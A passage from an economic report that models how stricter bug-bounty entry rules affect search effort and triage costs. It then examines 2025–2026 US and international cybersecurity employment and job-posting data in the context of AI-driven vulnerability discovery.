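| Researchers taking part | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Total search effort | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Company's cost if triage is free | 13.1 | 14.3 |
| Company's cost if triage is expensive (β = 0.8) | 20.5 | 17.2 |

In the model, which uses arbitrary units, two-thirds of the researchers leave and the others work about 17 percent harder, so total search effort falls by 60 percent. Triage falls by the same share because the model assumes it is proportional to search effort. Attackers then find more of the flaws first. The stricter rules save the company money only if β is above about 0.21, and this threshold rises with the damage an attack would cause.

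A company that can freely adjust its bounty can also cut its triage work by offering less. At a β of 0.2 under the looser rules, taking triage into account lowers the best bounty by 15 percent, from 20.5 to 17.3, and the number of researchers falls from about 26 to 15. In the main example, the company never gains from stricter entry rules, because it can discourage reports more cheaply by lowering the bounty. If β is above about 0.3, the best bounty is too low to attract anyone. Oyama and colleagues don't consider that case realistic, though it resembles curl's decision to stop paying bounties.

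The model leaves out low-quality reports, which are the reason platforms introduced the rules. It also assumes that every report takes equally long to check, though a worthless one may be quick to dismiss. It therefore probably understates the benefits of the stricter rules. It may also overstate the harm, because researchers and attackers often look for different flaws.

Companies can check their own records but may still be unable to tell whether a rule helped. Oyama and colleagues show that a rule has certainly helped if the savings on bounties and triage exceed the number of valid severe reports lost multiplied by the cost of a breach. If a company saves $200,000 and receives four fewer such reports, it can be sure the rule helped only if a breach would cost less than $50,000. The platform's statistics could also be misleading, because each remaining researcher wins more often when there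 are fewer competitors, even as more flaws go to attackers.

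## What the job market shows so far

Employees do most of the security work that companies pay for. If AI discovery has increased that work, the increase should eventually appear in employment, pay or job advertisements. Official US job counts end in 2025, before most of the surge in findings, and the available counts of US job advertisements for 2026 conflict.

### Thirteen years of growth

The US government's survey of employers first counted information security analysts as a separate occupation in May 2012. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2013) put their number at 72,670. By May 2025 there were 190,650, according to WageDex, which republishes the bureau's wage data. That is 2.6 times as many, or average growth of 7.7 percent a year.

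The Bureau of Labor Statistics also surveys households, and its *Employed full time* series shows a much steeper rise in the number of people working full time as security analysts.

| | Analysts, employer survey | Median hourly pay, employer survey | Full-time analysts, household survey | Median weekly pay, household survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 72,670 | $41.43 | 51,000 | $1,592 |
| 2022 | 163,690 | $53.85 | 156,000 | $2,076 |
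| 2023 | 175,350 | $57.87 | 209,000 | $2,133 |
| 2025 | 190,650 | $62.11 | 251,000 | $2,287 |

The household survey reaches few people in such a small occupation, so its results vary a lot from year to year. It shows the number of analysts rising 34 percent in 2023, while the employer survey shows a 7 percent rise. Its weekly pay figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series, fell from $2,424 in 2024 to $2,287 in 2025. That drop probably doesn't mean the typical analyst took a pay cut.

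The employer survey is safer to rely on, and it shows growth slowing. The number of analysts rose about 8.5 percent a year from 2012 to 2022, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 163,690. After May 2023, when the bureau counted 175,350, the number rose about 4.3 percent a year. The survey is slow to show changes, though. The bureau based its 2012 estimate on responses collected over three years, and such an estimate would show a sudden boom or slump only gradually.

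Pay is a rough sign of whether employers were short of analysts. The median analyst's hourly pay was 2.48 times that of the median American worker in 2012 and about 2.53 times in 2025. If demand had grown much faster than the supply of analysts, that ratio should have risen more. In WageDex's figures, analysts' relative gain since 2019 is somewhat larger, with their median pay up 29.5 percent compared with 24.5 percent for the typical occupation. An occupation growing this quickly also takes in many less experienced people, who hold the median down, so individual analysts may have done better than these figures suggest.

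### Would the jobs have come anyway?

Automated discovery spread during the same 13 years. Google launched OSS-Fuzz, GitHub built Dependabot into its site, and companies came to rely on scanners. This overlap alone doesn't show that automation created security jobs, or even that it does them no harm.

The employment record can't show whether automation added or eliminated analyst jobs, because nobody knows how many analysts there would have been without the tools. Over the same period, companies moved more of their business online, attacks became more frequent, and governments wrote more rules. The official count is 190,650 analysts. If those other changes alone would have raised the number to 220,000, automation eliminated about 29,000 jobs. If they would have raised it only to 160,000, automation added about 31,000.

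Employment in this occupation is also a poor measure of work on vulnerabilities. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*, an occupational profile updated in August 2026, lists eight typical duties, one of which is checking systems for vulnerabilities. Others include watching networks for break-ins, writing security standards and helping colleagues use security products. For example, employment could have grown because of phishing while the hours spent on vulnerabilities fell.

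In the same profile, the bureau predicts that the number of analysts will grow from 192,900 in 2025 (a slightly different count from the employer survey's) to 233,400 in 2035. That is an increase of 21 percent, compared with 3 percent for all occupations, but it averages only 1.9 percent a year, about a quarter of the rate since 2012. The bureau expects about 14,100 openings a year, about 4,000 of them from growth and the rest from people leaving the occupation.

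The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that increased use of AI will add to the need for security, but it doesn't try to estimate the effect of AI vulnerability discovery. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) explains that the bureau is generally conservative about adjusting for new technology and does so, for instance, when there is convincing evidence of a lasting structural change. It also recommends paying more attention to the direction and relative size of a projected change than to the exact number. The projection is a reason to doubt that the occupation is about to collapse, but it is weak evidence of how a tool announced in April 2026 will affect employment.

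### What employers advertised in 2026

Job advertisements are more up to date. In May, a New York Times article (reprinted in The Star as *One job that is growing in the AI era?*) reported that cybersecurity postings on the job site Glassdoor were 11 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Many reports of a security hiring boom rely on this figure.

The AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies that includes Google, Microsoft and the job site Indeed, also found growth. According to Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), postings in the G7 economies were 9.5 percent higher in the six months to March 2026 than in the same months a year earlier.

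By contrast, a later and larger count found a decline. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from the security staffing firm CyberSN, found 235,786 US postings between January and September, 26.4 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025 and the lowest total in the four years the firm has tracked.

| Who counted | Where | Months | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
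| AI Workforce Consortium | G7 | April to September 2025 | +6.8% |
| AI Workforce Consortium | G7 | October 2025 to March 2026 | +9.5% |
| Glassdoor | Not stated | January to March 2026 | +11% |
| CyberSN | United States | January to September 2026 | −26.4% |
| Canadian Cybersecurity Network | Canada | July to September 2026 | +64.7% |

The Canadian figure is the least useful of these. EconoTimes' *Canadian Cybersecurity Postings Rise as Junior Share Falls to 1.5%* (2026) reports that the network counted 728 postings, up from 442 a year earlier. But the network had also added job boards and changed its screening rules, and it may have counted some positions more than once.

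The Glassdoor and consortium figures both end in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so they can't reflect any hiring that the announcement caused. SiliconANGLE's *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (2026) reports that the consortium's figures came out on 20 August, which can make them seem more recent than they are. Some of the growth could still be due to earlier AI models, which were already finding flaws, or to worry about what later models would do.

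The 26.4 percent fall in CyberSN's count of job postings is also misleading, because it is measured against 2025, an unusually strong year. The 2026 total is only about 4 percent below the 244,911 postings for the same months of 2024, though it is 14 percent below 2023. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports that CyberSN's researchers can't tell whether employers want fewer people or the market has just returned to normal.

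Timing doesn't fully explain the disagreement between the counts. CyberSN found fewer postings than a year earlier in every month from January to August, including the quarter in which Glassdoor found 11 percent more. Its annual totals also imply about 72,000 postings in the last three months of 2025, down 23 percent from about 93,000 a year earlier. The consortium found growth of 9.5 percent in a six-month period that includes those three months. Postings in the other six G7 countries may have risen enough to outweigh a fall in the United States. The job sites may also have gained or lost customers, or the counts may define a cybersecurity job differently. CyberSN removes duplicates and sorts postings by the work they describe, so its total includes privacy lawyers and security salespeople.

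Comparing one source's counts over time is more reliable than comparing counts from different sources. Coker reports that CyberSN's numbers for the first three quarters of 2026 were within 1.5 percent of each other. They should have risen after the first quarter if Mythos had set off a general hiring boom in the United States. Summer is normally the busiest time of year for security postings, so a flat year is, if anything, slightly weak. Monthly disclosures of new flaws more than doubled between January and August, while employers advertised about as many security jobs as before.

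This is fairly good evidence against an immediate boom, but not against a later one. Many employers set headcount once a year, and an employer that couldn't tell whether a surge of findings was temporary would have had good reason to wait until 2027 to add staff. Most of the drop from 2025 had happened before April, so it isn't evidence that AI discovery destroyed jobs.

### Fewer penetration testers, more lawyers

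The argument about skills predicted that AI would hurt penetration testers and help application security engineers, and the postings move in that direction. Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, reports that CyberSN's count of penetration tester postings fell by nearly half from 2025. All security postings fell by about a quarter, so penetration testers' share of the market shrank by roughly 30 percent. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, when the total barely changed, several roles moved a good deal:

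| Role | Change in postings, second to third quarter |
|---|---|
| Cyber risk analyst | +20.2% |
| Security architect | +14.0% |
| Application security engineer | +9.9% |
| Security analyst | −11.3% |
| Red teamer (simulates a determined attacker) | −12.4% |
| Penetration tester | −26.6% |

One quarter is a short time, and CyberSN labels two of that quarter's other large changes as one-month spikes. CyberSN's "offense" group, which includes penetration testers, red teamers and application security engineers, made up 4.6 percent of postings in both 2023 and 2026, so some of the fall in penetration testing from 2025 may be a return to normal. It is also unclear from the counts whether companies stopped wanting penetration tests or started buying them from outside firms or AI vendors.

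Postings for the people most likely to fix flaws haven't grown. CyberSN's product security category consists mainly of DevSecOps engineers, who build security checks into the process of writing and releasing software. Its share of postings fell from 14.3 percent in 2023 to 12.8 percent in 2026. If companies were hiring specialists to work through a backlog of flaws in their own code, some of the growth should have appeared here.

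Governance, risk and compliance gained the most, rising from 9.4 percent of postings in 2023 to 14.8 percent in 2026. Because the overall market shrank, the number of postings in the category grew by less, about 36 percent. Zorz attributes much of the gain to privacy and cybersecurity attorneys, the only one of the ten largest roles with more postings than in 2025. New rules are a more likely cause than AI vulnerability discovery. The SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), based on a survey of about 1,000 people, reports that "regulatory hiring" rose from 40 to 95 percent, apparently meaning the share of organizations where regulation had affected hiring.

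The fastest growth was in a very small role, AI security engineer. Postings rose 268 percent to about 2,400, which implies about 650 a year earlier. The increase of 1,750 equals about 2 percent of the overall decline of 84,000 postings. Judging by the title, many of these engineers will protect companies' AI systems. That is new security work, but it doesn't address the flaws AI finds in other software.

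CyberSN also found a shift toward temporary work. Contract positions rose from 7.8 to 9.2 percent of all postings, and from 5.2 to 9.7 percent in the offense group. The total number of contract postings still fell, from about 25,000 to about 21,700, but permanent postings fell by a larger percentage. Employers may have preferred contractors because they faced a one-time surge of findings, or simply because they were nervous about the economy.

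### Senior titles and AI skills

Cisco reports that postings with a senior title rose 65 percent from a year earlier in the six months to March 2026, while those with a junior title rose 5.9 percent. In the half-year before that, senior titles rose 46.1 percent and junior titles fell 0.6 percent.

These percentages describe a small part of the market, since only 6.7 percent of postings had a senior title and 0.7 percent a junior one. If those shares refer to the latest six months, senior titles account for about 3 of the 9.5 percentage points of overall growth, and the 93 percent of postings with neither label grew about 7 percent. According to the report, a title is also partly a marketing choice. An employer can call the same job "senior security engineer" to attract better applicants.

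Other counts of junior jobs vary so much that they must be measuring different things. The Canadian Cybersecurity Network labeled 11 of its 728 postings (1.5 percent) as junior or entry-level, down from about 4.1 percent the previous quarter. CyberSN classified 9.5 percent of US postings as entry-level. The entry-level share was 24.1 percent for compliance jobs and 7.3 percent for jobs running security defenses. A beginner looking for work in 2026 therefore had a better chance of starting in audits than in work on software flaws.

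The low numbers are consistent with the worry that AI is removing the routine work juniors used to learn from. Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, says the job of the most junior analysts in security operations centers, who sort alerts about possible break-ins and look up known threats, is among those changing fastest. But that work is different from checking reports of flaws, so the job could disappear even if AI had never improved at finding flaws. According to EconoTimes, the Canadian network also cites small teams' need for people who can contribute immediately as a possible cause, and says it can't tell from its count which cause is responsible.

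Employers increasingly ask for AI skills, though estimates of the increase differ. In the consortium's data, the share of postings that require them doubled in a year, from 14.2 to 28.5 percent. CyberSN found that 14.6 percent of postings mentioned AI in the first nine months of 2026, slightly below the 15.1 percent of a year earlier, but the share reached 20 percent in September. US postings that require AI skills advertise median pay 14.9 percent higher than security postings in general. Some of that difference may be because the jobs are more senior or the companies pay everyone well, so learning AI skills wouldn't necessarily raise a security analyst's pay by that much.

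### What recruiters and employers report

Executive recruiters give the most enthusiastic accounts of demand. Austin Cowan of the search firm Heidrick & Struggles told the New York Times that roles that used to come up once a year now come up every week. Michael Piacente of the security recruiting firm Hitch Partners said requests for highly technical security executives had risen five- to sevenfold since the previous fall and had become more common since Anthropic began previewing Mythos. His firm was turning down work. Lea Kissner, LinkedIn's chief information security officer, expects to need people "to deal with the bug-pocalypse," according to The Star.

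In Coker's figures, by contrast, postings for chief information security officers fell from 4,632 in the first nine months of 2025 to 2,832 in 2026. Both accounts could be accurate, because companies often fill top jobs through search firms without advertising them, and a few dozen extra searches would overwhelm a small firm without affecting national totals. Postings did rise 19.5 percent between the second and third quarters. Deidre Diamond, who runs CyberSN, suspects that turnover among other executives explains much of the volatility, since security hiring can stall until a new chief executive has set priorities. She also thinks some companies may have eliminated security leaders and then found they needed them.

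The same New York Times article describes a harder job market for people below that level. Brian Gaudenti, a security engineer with more than a decade of experience, left a large technology company in November 2025 and at first struggled to find another job. An AI startup hired him in April after he added programs he had built with AI to his portfolio.

Surveys of employers are also mixed. *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 56 percent of respondents to a survey by the security company Barracuda had seen staff reductions linked to AI, divided evenly between entry-level and higher positions. Half said security teams were expected to support growing digital operations with no additional resources. The survey, taken in October, is one of the few conducted well after the Mythos announcement, but it measures how many organizations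 made cuts, not how many jobs they cut. An organization that eliminated one position out of 200 counts the same as one that eliminated half its team, and either may have hired people for other security roles. Barracuda also sells security products that use AI, so it benefits if companies believe AI can do more of the work.

The largest recent survey came too early to measure any effect of Mythos. ISC2, a membership organization for security professionals, surveyed 16,029 of them for *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities*, published on 4 December 2025. Thirty-six percent reported budget cuts and 24 percent reported layoffs, both one percentage point lower than in 2024. ISC2 describes conditions as stabilizing after a bad year.

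A third of ISC2's respondents said their organization didn't have the resources to staff its security team adequately, according to ITPro's *Cyber budget cuts are slowing down*. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cybersecurity Skills Gaps Now Outpace Headcount Shortages, ISC2 Workforce Study Finds* (2025) adds that 95 percent reported at least one skills gap and that 72 percent thought cutting security staff made a breach more likely. These answers suggest that the work required exceeds the work paid for. They are often cited as proof of strong demand for workers, but an organization can truthfully report a staff shortage for years without advertising any jobs.

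In May 2026, Cisco asked 8,000 security leaders to choose up to three priorities for the next two years, which may indicate where any new money will go. Of those leaders, 36 percent chose AI-powered defense, 27 percent chose application security, and 25 percent chose investment in people. The answers don't rule out more hiring, since someone has to run the new tools, but most of the leaders didn't choose investment in people as a top priority.

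### What a count of postings leaves out

Employers may never fill a job they post, and one posting can lead to several hires. Most importantly, employers advertise to replace people who leave as well as to expand. CyberSN counted 235,786 US postings in nine months, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 14,100 openings a year for security analysts. CyberSN covers many more roles, but much of the difference probably comes from people moving between employers, which the bureau doesn't count.

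Because of this, postings can fall while employment rises. Suppose companies employ 1,000 security engineers. In a normal year 150 move to other employers and the companies create 50 new positions, so they advertise 200 jobs. If workers become nervous and only 100 move, the companies advertise 150 jobs, a drop of 25 percent, even though employment still grows by 5 percent. A fall about as large as the one CyberSN reported could happen even if no jobs were lost.

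Postings also miss most of the people outside the security team who work on flaws. Bounty hunters and volunteer maintainers aren't hired through job postings. A consulting firm may send the same contractor to ten clients, none of which posts a job. Developers matter most because there are so many of them. If each of the 2.5 million developers in the United States spent an additional 1 percent of their time on security fixes, the extra work would equal that of 25,000 full-time workers, or 13 percent of the country's security analysts, without any employer having to post a job.

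In April 2026, more than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's Firefox fixes. If existing staff do this kind of work, paid security labor could increase greatly while the number of security job postings stays flat.

### A comparison that could isolate AI discovery

Measuring how AI discovery affected hiring requires an estimate of what hiring would have been without it. One way is to compare roles that deal with newly found flaws, such as application security engineer, with security roles that mostly don't, such as the engineers who manage employees' passwords and access rights. AI discovery should mainly affect the first group, while a weak economy should affect both.

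If E is the percentage change in postings for the exposed roles between the first and third quarters, and C is the change for the comparison roles, the estimated effect is

(E − C) in 2026 − (E − C) in an average earlier year

Subtracting the gap from earlier years removes seasonal differences between the roles. Suppose that in 2026 postings for the exposed roles rise 10 percent and those for the comparison roles fall 5 percent, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the gap is normally 5 points at that time of year, AI discovery might account for the other 10.

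CyberSN's published changes by role start in the second quarter, after the Mythos announcement, so they can't be used for this estimate. But CyberSN has monthly counts going back to 2023 and could probably calculate a first version now.

The method has some serious weaknesses. A company might pay for application security engineers by canceling other security positions. If there were 1,000 postings of each type and companies converted 50 from one to the other, the gap would grow by 10 percentage points while the total stayed the same. AI is also changing the comparison roles, and it would be hard to find a security job it hasn't affected. April is only an approximate starting date, because about 50 organizations got access to Mythos Preview then and others got comparable tools later.

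Attackers also got better tools at about the same time, and comparing employers would help separate that effect from the effect of AI discovery. Companies that write their own software and companies that only run other people's both face more dangerous attackers, but only the first group can use AI to find thousands of flaws that they then have to repair themselves. If hiring rose equally in both groups, fear of attacks would be the more likely explanation. If it rose mainly among companies that write software, especially those that started using AI discovery early, the findings would be the more likely cause.

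Even a good study of job postings would measure only advertised jobs. To measure paid work, researchers would need company records of who worked on each flaw and for how long, including developers whose job titles don't mention security.
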